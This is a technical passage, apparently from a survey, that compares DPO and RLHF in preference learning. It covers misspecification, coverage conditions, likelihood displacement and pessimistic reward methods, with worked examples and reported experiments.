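DPO approximately agrees with RLHF when pairs come from π_ref and reward gaps are small, even if the class is misspecified. For small gaps, each KL term is about one eighth of the squared error in the reward difference. If π_ref draws both responses independently, the average squared error is proportional to the variance of the reward error under π_ref. For large β, minimising that variance gives the same parameters as maximising the regularised objective within the class. The two methods can still differ when reward gaps are larger. The risk of disagreement is greatest when someone else has chosen which responses to compare, as with many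 public datasets.

### Giving the fit more freedom

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset δ(x, y) to each implicit reward. The quantity inside the sigmoid becomes DPO's difference of implicit rewards plus δ(x, y_w) − δ(x, y_l). Unrestricted offsets could explain all the labels by themselves and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO requires

E_ref[ δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0,

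where the gradient is with respect to the network's parameters, taken at π_ref. The left-hand side is the rate at which the expected value of δ changes as the parameters move away from π_ref. An allowed offset is therefore a part of the reward that no small change of the policy can increase.

In the example, the condition forces the first two responses to have equal offsets and leaves the third free. The true rewards (2, 3, 1) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy class can express, and the allowed offset (2.5, 2.5, 1). The expressible part gives βθ = −0.5, or θ = −0.05, regardless of which pairs appear most often in the dataset. For general policy classes, the paper proves that AuxDPO's minimum approaches the RLHF solution as β grows.

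The experiments tested three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and RewardBench V2 is a set of prompts, each with one better and one worse response. For each test, the researchers trained the model either on another part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. AuxDPO ranked the better response higher more often than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training set.

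The largest gaps between DPO and AuxDPO appeared after training on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench V2, DPO lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 8% relative to its starting point, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. The 8-billion-parameter model also generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions, and 25% were correct before training. After training on UltraFeedback, 27% were correct with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, the figures were 47% and 52%.

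AuxDPO's advantage was especially large when the researchers trained only a small part of the network, as expected if AuxDPO corrects for a restricted policy class.

It is less clear why AuxDPO helps when the whole network is trainable. In practice, AuxDPO has one offset for each response in the dataset, and the condition requires the sum of the responses' gradients, weighted by these offsets, to equal zero. If the gradients are linearly independent, which is likely when parameters far outnumber responses, every offset must be zero, which makes AuxDPO identical to DPO. The smallest model has about 600 million parameters, while the training part of RewardBench V2 has only about 3,000 responses. The implementation penalises violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, so the offsets need not be zero. They may help by absorbing noisy or unusual labels, but that isn't the mechanism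 in the theorem.

### Which class is wrong decides which method wins

RLHF uses a reward class and a policy class, and either can be misspecified. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO in each case on the regularised objective, first with exact optimisation and unlimited data.

| | Policy class contains π_β | Policy class does not contain π_β |
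|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains r* | Both reach the optimum | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward class does not contain r* | DPO is at least as good | Depends on the classes |

If the policy class is misspecified but the reward class is not, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy for it. DPO returns a policy from the same class, so it cannot do better and may do worse, as in the three-response example. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO doesn't move from π_ref, although Gopalan and colleagues note that this case relies on an unusually symmetric reward.

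DPO has the advantage when the reward class is misspecified but the policy class is not. RLHF then maximises a mistaken reward, whereas DPO never uses the reward class, and its policy class contains a policy whose implicit reward is exactly right.

When both classes are wrong, the result depends on how they are wrong. If the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, reward fitting and DPO solve the same problem and choose the same reward. The optimal policy for that reward is in the policy class, so RLHF returns the same policy as DPO. In the three-response example, an RLHF reward model restricted to multiples of (1, −1, 0) would lead to the same mistake, θ = 0.1. Shi and colleagues show that, in this setting, online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy during training, can outperform both methods. New comparisons change the weights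 in the projection, but they aren't available when the dataset is fixed.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) compares RLHF and DPO on finite data when rewards are linear in d_R known features and the log-probabilities of policies are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. If both classes are correctly specified and β is fixed, the error from n comparisons is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/n for DPO. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, the bounds are about 0.03 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants. With 1,000 features each and the same dataset, DPO has the smaller bound, 0.01 against 0.1. Nika et al. expect RLHF to have the advantage for language models, where parameters usually outnumber comparisons.

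DPO's faster rate in n may not be a real advantage. Its bound gets worse as β shrinks, and when β is chosen to balance this against the bias from the penalty, the error is of order √(d_P/n), which shrinks no faster in n than RLHF's. Zhao and colleagues later proved a 1/n rate on the regularised objective for methods that fit an explicit reward, so RLHF's slower rate is probably due to the analysis rather than the method. The difference between d_R and d_P matters more than the difference in rates.

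Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is not linear in the reward features, while still assuming that the policy class contains π_β. RLHF then has an additional error, proportional to the mismatch, that more data cannot remove, whereas DPO can control its additional error through β. This case, the lower left of the table, requires policy features that express something the reward features miss. If both methods use the same features and the policy class also contains π_ref, every log-ratio is linear in those features, so DPO cannot represent a nonlinear reward either.

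### Does DPO need an optimum that agrees with the labels?

Yang and colleagues propose a different condition. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, in every pair in the dataset, the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. By the formula for π_β,

log[ π_β(y_w|x)/π_β(y_l|x) ] = log[ π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] + [ r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l) ]/β.

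The left side is negative when π_ref favours y_l strongly enough to outweigh the reward gap divided by β. The RLHF policy then still gives the worse response higher probability, because moving further from π_ref would increase the penalty by more than it increases the reward.

The two-response example with β = 1 violates the condition, because the RLHF optimum gives the better response a probability of only 0.23. But DPO reaches the same policy. People prefer the better response 73% of the time, so DPO's expected loss is smallest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, which happens when the policy gives the better response a probability of 0.23. The log-ratio identity holds whichever response π_β favours, because it describes how the policy changes from π_ref.

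Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid in either case, but maintain that the objectives differ. To prove this, they raise the probability of y_w slightly above its value under π_β and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the comparisons that y_w wins. In the example, y_l wins 27% of the time, and including those comparisons cancels the improvement to first order. The calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so if it were correct, it would apply to pairs that satisfy the condition too, and would contradict the other half of their theorem.

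A one-sided calculation does apply when each pair in the dataset has a single label. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by pushing the implicit rewards of the two responses further apart without limit. This overfitting doesn't depend on which response π_β favours, and a sufficiently flexible reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem.

The paper's evidence is better on its practical concern, poor reference policies. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition. The log-odds of the preferred response under π_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term in the formula above averaged only 0.20. Such large log-odds don't necessarily mean that the reference policy is poor, since longer responses have lower probabilities whatever their quality. The rewards may also be on the wrong scale. An average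 of 0.20 at β = 0.1 implies a reward gap of 0.02, and with a gap that small, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the better response is preferred only 50.5% of the time. Larger gaps would reduce the number of violations.

The researchers then deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They trained on the remaining comparisons with DPO or with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds to the RLHF objective a term that directly favours y_w over y_l. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the ordinary reference policy and a different judge, the methods were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO.

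These results suggest that DPO recovers poorly from a bad starting point. One reason is that the weight on each pair in DPO's gradient falls as the policy shifts towards the preferred response. If π_ref favours the worse response by 46.7 in log-odds and β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time training has made the two responses equally likely.

But the experiments don't show that DPO departed from the RLHF solution, because the researchers didn't train an RLHF policy from the same poor reference policies. RLHF with the same β would also stay near a bad π_ref. CPO probably did better because its objective relies less on the reference policy. Whether that is an improvement depends on the labels, because CPO also follows wrong labels more closely.

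### What a next-token model can represent

Whether a language model can represent π_β depends partly on how it generates text. Any distribution over responses is a product of next-token probabilities, so writing one token at a time is not a restriction in itself. The difficulty lies in computing those probabilities. For π_β,

π_β(next token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(next token | text so far) · E_ref[ exp(r*/β) ],

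where the expectation runs over all the ways π_ref might complete the response after that token. The model must anticipate the reward of text it has not yet written.

For example, suppose that π_ref begins a response with A or B equally often. After A, it writes an excellent ending with a reward of 1 10% of the time, and otherwise a useless one with a reward of 0. After B, the reward is always 0.5. At β = 0.1, π_β begins with A about 15 times as often as with B, because it also makes the excellent ending much more likely. If π_ref wrote that ending only 0.1% of the time, π_β would begin with B about six times as often as with A. The rewards are the same in both cases, so a policy network has to learn about π_ref's later behaviour as well as the rewards.

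A reward model doesn't have this problem because it scores the finished response. Shi and colleagues show that this difference can affect how much data each method needs. They construct a problem with a sparse reward, one that depends on only a few features, in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to recover a useful reward. DPO needs more because the target for a next-token policy mixes the reward with π_ref, which hides the sparsity.

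*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) treats the assumption that π_β's next-token probabilities have a simple linear form as a regularised version of linear Q*, which assumes that optimal future reward is linear in known features. It uses a two-token construction to show that the assumption about π_β is substantive even when the reward is a sum of linear terms, one per token.

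When the reward is 1 for valid responses and 0 for others, the target π_β approaches π_ref restricted to valid responses as β approaches zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites results from 2021 and 2024 proving that, for some ordinary autoregressive models and simple validity checks, no autoregressive model can match this limit.

Logic puzzles show why. If the prompt is a long logical formula and the response assigns true or false to each variable, checking the response is easy. But to be sure of generating a valid response, the model must determine after each token whether any valid completion remains, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this for every formula. Researchers suspect but have not proved that a language model can be unable to represent the exact target even when the check is only for one particular word. These results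 concern exact representation in chosen cases and don't establish how closely a large network can approximate π_β for human preferences.

A policy class that cannot represent π_β may still achieve a high reward. With the true reward, maximising the regularised objective within a class selects the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_β), and at small β this favours reward over similarity to π_ref. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, but the policy conditions the last token only on the middle one.

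At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. Almost every response was valid, so the policy had almost no suboptimality in expected reward, but it had lost nearly all the variety of π_ref. Some policies in the same class were much closer to the target distribution but produced valid responses less often. Policies trained in a larger class that contained the target also collapsed at small β when gradient ascent started from π_ref, so realisability alone did not prevent the loss of variety.

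## Why DPO and plain reward maximisation need wider coverage

DPO and plain reward maximisation can select a policy much worse than a good comparator, even when the data cover that comparator and the reward class contains the true reward. Both choose the policy that scores best under a fitted reward, and a policy can score best because the fitted reward overestimates its true reward.

### Underestimates and overestimates

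Let Ĵ(π) be the expected fitted reward of π, with a constant added so that Ĵ(π_ref) = J(π_ref). The suboptimality of the learned policy π̂ is then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ] + [ Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ].

The first bracket is the amount by which the fitted reward underestimates the comparator, and the last is the amount by which it overestimates the learned policy. If π̂ maximises the fitted reward, the middle bracket is never positive, so we can drop it. A change of measure on each of the other two gives

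J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √( C^{π*} · E ) + √( C^{π̂} · E ),

where E is half the mean squared error in reward differences on pairs from π_ref.

Single-policy concentrability bounds C^{π*} but not C^{π̂}, so a theorem of this kind must assume all-policy concentrability. Huang and colleagues say this crude bound is tight for DPO and other methods without pessimism.

The same analysis applies to DPO because its policy π̂ is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Substituting β log[π̂/π_ref] into the formula for π_β returns π̂. The KL penalty changes only the middle bracket, which is now at most β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref). The first term is a bias that comes from penalising the comparator. The second term offsets some of the overestimate, but usually too little.

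For a policy that always writes a response with reference probability one in a million, C^π is a million, so the overestimate can be 1,000 times √E. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 13.8. If the response is a thousand times rarer, the possible overestimate grows by a factor of about 32, while the divergence rises to 20.7.

### An example with four actions

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four actions in which this happens. The reference policy gives the actions probabilities of 1/2, 1/(2n), 1/(2n) and (n − 2)/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The two candidate rewards differ only on the two rare actions. The table shows the case n = 10, and its last column gives DPO's policy at β = 0.2 if DPO selects the wrong reward.

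| Action | π_ref | True reward | Wrong reward | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ (safe) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.436 |
| a₁ (good) | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.004 |
| a₂ (bad) | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.531 |
| a₃ (useless) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 |

The policy class contains only the KL-regularised optimum for each of the two candidate rewards, so realisability holds. The comparator that always takes the safe action has C^π = 2, so single-policy concentrability holds too.

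With ten comparisons, about 12% of datasets contain neither rare action. Both rewards then fit the labels equally well, and DPO may return the policy for the wrong one. As n grows, this share approaches 13.5% rather than zero, because the rare actions become rarer as fast as the dataset expands. Even a dataset that contains a rare action can be misleading, because people prefer a₀ in 38% of comparisons between a₀ and a₁, and that label favours the wrong reward.

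Under the wrong reward r, DPO multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/0.2). The resulting weights are 0.5 · e^2.5 = 6.09 for the safe action, 0.05 · e^5 = 7.42 for the bad one, and 0.05 and 0.40 for the other two actions. Dividing by their sum gives the DPO column. The policy's expected true reward is 0.22, which is 0.28 below the safe action's reward and also below π_ref's 0.30 before training.

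All of this loss comes from overestimating the learned policy. The fitted reward is correct for the safe action, so the first bracket is zero. The middle bracket is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. The last bracket is 0.53, because the learned policy's value is 0.75 under the fitted reward but is actually 0.22. The three brackets sum to 0.28.

### Why a larger β gives bias instead

Raising β keeps the policy closer to π_ref, which makes the bad action less likely. But π_ref often takes the useless action, so a policy close to it often does too. The next table again assumes n = 10 and the wrong reward.

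| β | Safe action | Bad action | Useless action | Loss against the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain reward maximisation) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| No training (π_ref) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The bad action overtakes the safe one when e^(1/(2β)) exceeds n, that is, when β is below 1/(2 log n). This threshold is 0.22 for ten comparisons and 0.036 for a million, so even a large increase in data allows only a slightly smaller β.

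In this one-prompt problem, a middle value of β works once n is large enough. At β = 1/log n, the bad and useless actions both become rare, and the loss falls roughly as 1/√n. To show that no β works in general, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally frequent prompt, on which the safe action has a small reward ζ and the other actions have none. A β large enough to avoid the bad action on the original prompt is then too large for the policy to respond to ζ. With ζ = 1/(2 log n), for example, any β above the threshold gives an average loss of at least 0.067/log n over the two prompts. Bringing this bound below 0.001 would take about 10^29 comparisons. The chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues has an error of order 1/√n on the same problem.

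This is a worst-case argument, because the problem changes with n. If the bad action's reference probability stayed fixed, we could learn its true reward from enough comparisons. But a language model always has responses too rare to appear in its dataset, so some version of the difficulty remains at any realistic n.

### What fresh samples add

DPO computes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, whereas RLHF computes the KL penalty on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no human labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference lets RLHF succeed under a weaker coverage condition than DPO.

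The DPO guarantee requires global coverage, meaning that no policy has a density ratio to π_ref above some constant C_glo. The RLHF guarantee requires such a bound, with a constant C_KL in place of C_glo, only for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most some radius. If fitted rewards lie between −R′ and R′, this radius can be set to 2R′/β. The RLHF policy π̂ scores at least as well as π_ref on the fitted regularised objective, and the KL penalty for π_ref is zero, so β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) cannot exceed the largest possible gain in reward, 2R′.

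If the fitted reward has a mean squared error of ε on the data, the shortfall on the regularised objective is of order C_glo · √ε for DPO and C_KL · √ε for RLHF. These theorems assume that ε is small, which may be impossible with a misspecified class, so they are consistent with the example of Gopalan and colleagues, in which DPO fails despite full coverage.

Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that DPO needs global coverage. The reference policy π_ref gives the third response zero probability. Suppose that, after allowing for the normalising constant, the implicit reward of a policy π is √ε below the true reward on each of the other two. Its mean squared error is only ε, but π gives each of those two responses e^(−√ε/β) times its optimal probability and puts the rest on the third. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the third response gets a probability of 9.5%, so KL(π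 ‖ π_ref) is infinite and the regularised objective is minus infinity.

The weaker condition is still very demanding for language models, because a KL divergence limits the average log-ratio but not the largest ratio. Among 10^470 possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of 10^−470 or less. If its probability is exactly 10^−470, a policy that follows π_ref 99% of the time and writes this response the other 1% has a KL divergence of about 11 from π_ref. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the radius is 20, so this policy is inside it and C_KL is at least 10^468. The bound on the reward directly gives a better limit, since no density ratio of the RLHF policy can exceed e^(2R′/β), or about 485 million here, but this is still too large for a useful guarantee.

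Fresh samples also make no difference in the four-action example. Reward learning in RLHF could select the same wrong reward from the two candidates, and exact optimisation would then return the same policy as DPO. Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage isn't enough for KL-regularised RLHF, and the two-prompt problem confirms this. Their separation between RLHF and DPO therefore depends mainly on whether rewards are bounded. Developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, but nothing in the DPO loss limits the log-ratio on a response outside the data.

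### HyPO

Song and colleagues proposed HyPO, a hybrid method that adds the missing KL control to DPO without needing a reward model. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs, generates unlabelled responses from the current policy, and uses those responses to estimate and penalise KL(π ‖ π_ref).

They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts with two language models from the open Pythia family, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are means over three runs.

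| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy, but it remained behind RLHF. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 26.0% before training, 28.4% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 30.7% after training on it with HyPO.

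The theorem probably doesn't explain these gains. C^π is at least e^KL, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the larger HyPO model, C^π is therefore above 10^21, which makes any bound that depends on it too loose to be useful. The experiment is better evidence that a penalty on the policy's own samples helps in practice than that HyPO satisfies the coverage condition.

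### Would DPO ever output the bad policy?

Song and colleagues show that a policy with small error and infinite divergence exists. Gopalan and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear whether DPO can return such a policy.

The DPO loss doesn't rule out the bad policy. In the construction, both covered responses lose the same proportion of their probability, so the ratio between them is still optimal. The loss depends only on that ratio, so the bad policy minimises it exactly, even with unlimited labels. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, rescaling a minimiser's probabilities on the covered responses and distributing the rest in any way among the other responses gives another minimiser.

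Finite data leaves the policy even more freedom. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider pairs that share no responses, each with one label, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero, provided that those of the preferred responses stay positive. Almost all the probability can then go to responses that never appear in the data. A larger β can slow the approach to such a policy but does not change the limit.

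But the objection is stronger when we consider that training starts at π_ref and follows a particular path. If every response has its own score and a softmax turns scores into probabilities, a gradient step on a pair raises one score, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. A response with zero probability therefore stays at zero, and one that has a tiny probability and is missing from the data can gain only through normalisation. In the three-response case, this gain is small unless π_ref strongly favours one of the covered responses. Infinite divergence is also impossible for an ordinary softmax network, because it gives every response a positive probability. Huang and colleagues rule it out by defining their version of DPO to exclude any policy that gives positive probability to responses with zero probability under π_ref.

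So the construction shows what the DPO loss leaves undetermined, not what training will do. The case for wider coverage doesn't depend on this construction, because in the four-action example DPO has only two policies to choose from, and a few unlucky labels are enough to make the wrong one the unique minimiser. Real networks lie between these cases. They use shared parameters to score different responses, so training on one pair also changes the scores of responses absent from the data.

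### When both responses become less likely

One sign of this is that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, including the preferred one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers that report the effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that average log-probabilities also fall on held-out pairs.

The DPO loss can decrease even when the preferred response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the implicit reward gap grows by β log 5, the same as if the preferred response had become five times as likely and the rejected one had not changed. The probability that both responses lose must go to other responses.

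In the four-action example, a dataset without the rare actions contains only a₀ and a₃. DPO at β = 0.2 lowers the probability of a₀ from 0.50 to 0.44 and that of a₃ from 0.40 to 0.03, and moves the lost probability to an action that isn't in the data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the restricted reward class, which forces DPO to extrapolate. But the two probabilities fall by the same amounts if DPO happens to select the correct reward. The lost probability then goes to the good action, and the expected reward is 0.75 instead of 0.22. We therefore can't tell whether training has succeeded from the fall in the probabilities of actions in the data.

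Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO should lower the probability of both responses in the data. Suppose the reward is linear in known features, π_ref is uniform over three responses with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the second response's features are the average of the other two's. The data compare only the first two responses, which reveals their reward gap of 4.5, and linearity implies the same gap between the second and third. At β = 1, DPO correctly raises the third response's probability to 99% and lowers the other two. (Their printed proof assigns the rewards in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst.)

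Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study which responses gain probability in real models when the preferred response loses it. They call this loss "likelihood displacement", and describe it as catastrophic when the responses that gain are much worse. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

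This can happen because of how a language model scores words. It multiplies each possible next word's vector by a vector that represents the text so far. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors are single numbers: −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1. A step of +1 lowers the score of "No" by one, lowers "Never" by two and raises "Yes" by one. Training has raised "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it has also made "Yes" more likely.

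For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that displacement is worse when the model represents the two responses similarly. Kim, Bai and colleagues observed no displacement after one gradient step on a single pair, but did after one step on many pairs, which they attribute to similarities in meaning between responses. These findings are compatible, since Razin and colleagues measured the largest fall over a whole training run and chose pairs of words that included near-synonyms.

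The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences intended to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented the fall more effectively than adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses.

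## Optimising against the worst plausible reward

DPO and plain reward maximisation each fit a single reward, and they fail when that reward overestimates a policy's value. The most direct form of pessimism keeps every reward that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any of these rewards, then selects the policy with the highest score.

### Why only the comparator's coverage remains

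Let J_r(π) be the expected reward of π under a candidate r, and let π_base be a fixed baseline policy, which removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. The confidence set contains every r in the class whose log-likelihood is within a tolerance ζ of the maximum. The pessimistic value of a policy is

V(π) = the smallest value of J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) over all r in the confidence set.

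The tolerance has to be large enough for the set to include the true reward r*. For a finite class of |R| rewards, ζ = log(|R|/δ) is enough. When r* generates the labels, the ratio of their probability under any fixed r to their probability under r* averages exactly 1, so it exceeds |R|/δ with probability at most δ/|R|. Summing over the class, the probability that any reward's ratio exceeds |R|/δ is at most δ, so r* is in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, ζ is 16.8, and the set contains every reward under which the labels are at least one twenty-millionth as probable as under the best fit.

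Now write A(π) for the true advantage J(π) − J(π_base), and split the suboptimality as in the previous section, with V in place of the fitted value:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ A(π*) − V(π*) ] + [ V(π*) − V(π̂) ] + [ V(π̂) − A(π̂) ].

The last bracket is the overestimate of the learned policy's value, which was the source of DPO's problem. It cannot be positive here, because V is a minimum over a set that includes r*. The middle bracket cannot be positive either, because π̂ maximises V. The first bracket is the most by which any reward in the set underestimates the comparator's value. All these rewards fit the labels well, so their mean squared error on the data is of order ζ/n. A change of measure for the comparator alone then gives a bound of order √(C · ζ/n), which does not depend on the coverage of π̂.

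In the four-action problem, a dataset without the rare actions leaves both candidate rewards in the set. Always taking the bad action has a worst value of 0, while always taking the safe action has a worst value of 0.5, the highest any policy can achieve. Some policies that take the good and bad actions equally often match this worst value, and their true reward is also 0.5. One unlucky label does not remove the true reward from the set. If the good action loses one comparison with the safe action, the log-likelihood of the true reward falls by 0.5 relative to the wrong one, well within the tolerance of log(2/0.05), or about 3.7.

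### Linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues worked this out for rewards of the form θ · φ(x, y), where φ lists d known features of a prompt and response. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid around the fitted coefficients θ̂. It is narrow in directions along which the compared responses often differ and long in the others. The minimum over an ellipsoid has a closed form:

V(π) = θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f · ‖ Σ^(−1/2) (φ_π − v) ‖.

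Here φ_π is the average feature vector of π's responses, v is a baseline vector, and Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the data. The radius f shrinks like √(d/n). The second term is a penalty that is large for a policy whose average features differ from the baseline in directions the comparisons rarely covered.

The resulting suboptimality is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) times the comparator's norm ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ_π* − v)‖, with a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. This norm is the reward-class coefficient C_r. In the earlier example, where reward depends on the number of citations, C_r is about 3.9 for the policy that always gives the rare response, which matches the C_r² of about 15 found there.

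A poor choice of v can make the bound useless. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals only the second coefficient, so the norm for the first response is infinite with v = 0 but at most 1 with v = (1, 0).

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case. The pessimistic policy's error shrinks like 1/√n in the problem where the greedy policy stays at least 0.1 below the best one however large n is. The guarantee also holds when developers split rankings of several responses into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, but n then counts rankings rather than pairs.

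The ellipsoid is not available when the reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original, serves a similar purpose, but the two-prompt problem in the previous section shows that such a penalty cannot replace pessimism in general. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* stays closer to the linear theory. It estimates uncertainty from the last layer of the reward model and trains the policy against the worst reward within that uncertainty. Rashidinejad and Tian object that such estimates are justified only if the network behaves almost linearly.

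### General reward classes

FREEHAND, the method of Zhan and colleagues, defines the confidence set by likelihood, as above, so it works for any class of rewards. It needs three assumptions:

- The probability of a preference is a known increasing function of the reward difference, such as the sigmoid.
- The reward class contains r*.
- All rewards in the class lie between 0 and r_max.

The method searches over all policies, so policy realisability is not among the assumptions. Its suboptimality is at most of order

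κ · C_r · √( log(N/δ) / n ),

where N measures the size of the reward class, much as a covering number does, and C_r is the reward-class coefficient, about 3.9 in the citation example. The factor κ is one over the smallest slope of the preference function. For the sigmoid it is about 5 when r_max = 1 and about 150 when r_max = 5.

To value even one policy, the method must search all networks that satisfy the likelihood constraint for the one that gives the policy the lowest value, and the answer changes whenever the policy changes. Zhan and colleagues describe this step as computationally hard in general and suggest using a Lagrange multiplier to move the constraint into the objective as a penalty.

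### From a max–min problem to DPO plus fine-tuning

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a penalised problem of this kind and turn it into a loss that is almost as simple as DPO's. Let L(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the labels. They solve

max over π, min over r of L(r) + η · [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The adversary can now choose any reward in the class, but a reward that contradicts the labels increases L(r). The constant η sets how much the adversary gains by lowering the policy's value.

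For the guarantee, consider a reward whose root mean squared error on the data is Δ. It can underrate the comparator by up to C_r · Δ, but it costs the adversary about 2Δ²/(1 + e^R)² in likelihood, where R is the largest possible reward. Dividing this cost by η and choosing the worst Δ gives a loss of at most C_r² · η · (1 + e^R)²/8. With η of order √(log(N/δ)/n) and β = 1/√n, the total suboptimality is of order

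[ (1 + e^R)² · (C_r² + 1) · √(log(N/δ)) + KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ] / √n.

This bound contains C_r², whereas FREEHAND's contains C_r, so the factor in the citation example is 15 instead of 3.9. Choosing η in proportion to 1/C_r would remove the square, but C_r depends on the true reward, which is unknown.

Four steps then lead to the practical loss:

1. Exchange the order, so that the minimum over r comes first and the policy responds to a known reward.
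2. Solve for the policy. For a given r, the best policy is π_r, with probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and the maximum of J_r(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of β log Z_r(x).
3. Substitute this maximum. The remaining problem is to minimise L(r) + η · E[ β log Z_r(x) − r(x, y) ], with y drawn from the baseline.
4. Replace r by β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r. The log Z_r terms cancel, L(r) becomes the DPO loss, and the rest becomes −ηβ · E[log π_r(y|x)] plus a constant.

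The last expression is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on responses from the baseline. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so the method is DPO plus continued fine-tuning on y_w. Rashidinejad and Tian also credit this combination to *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024).

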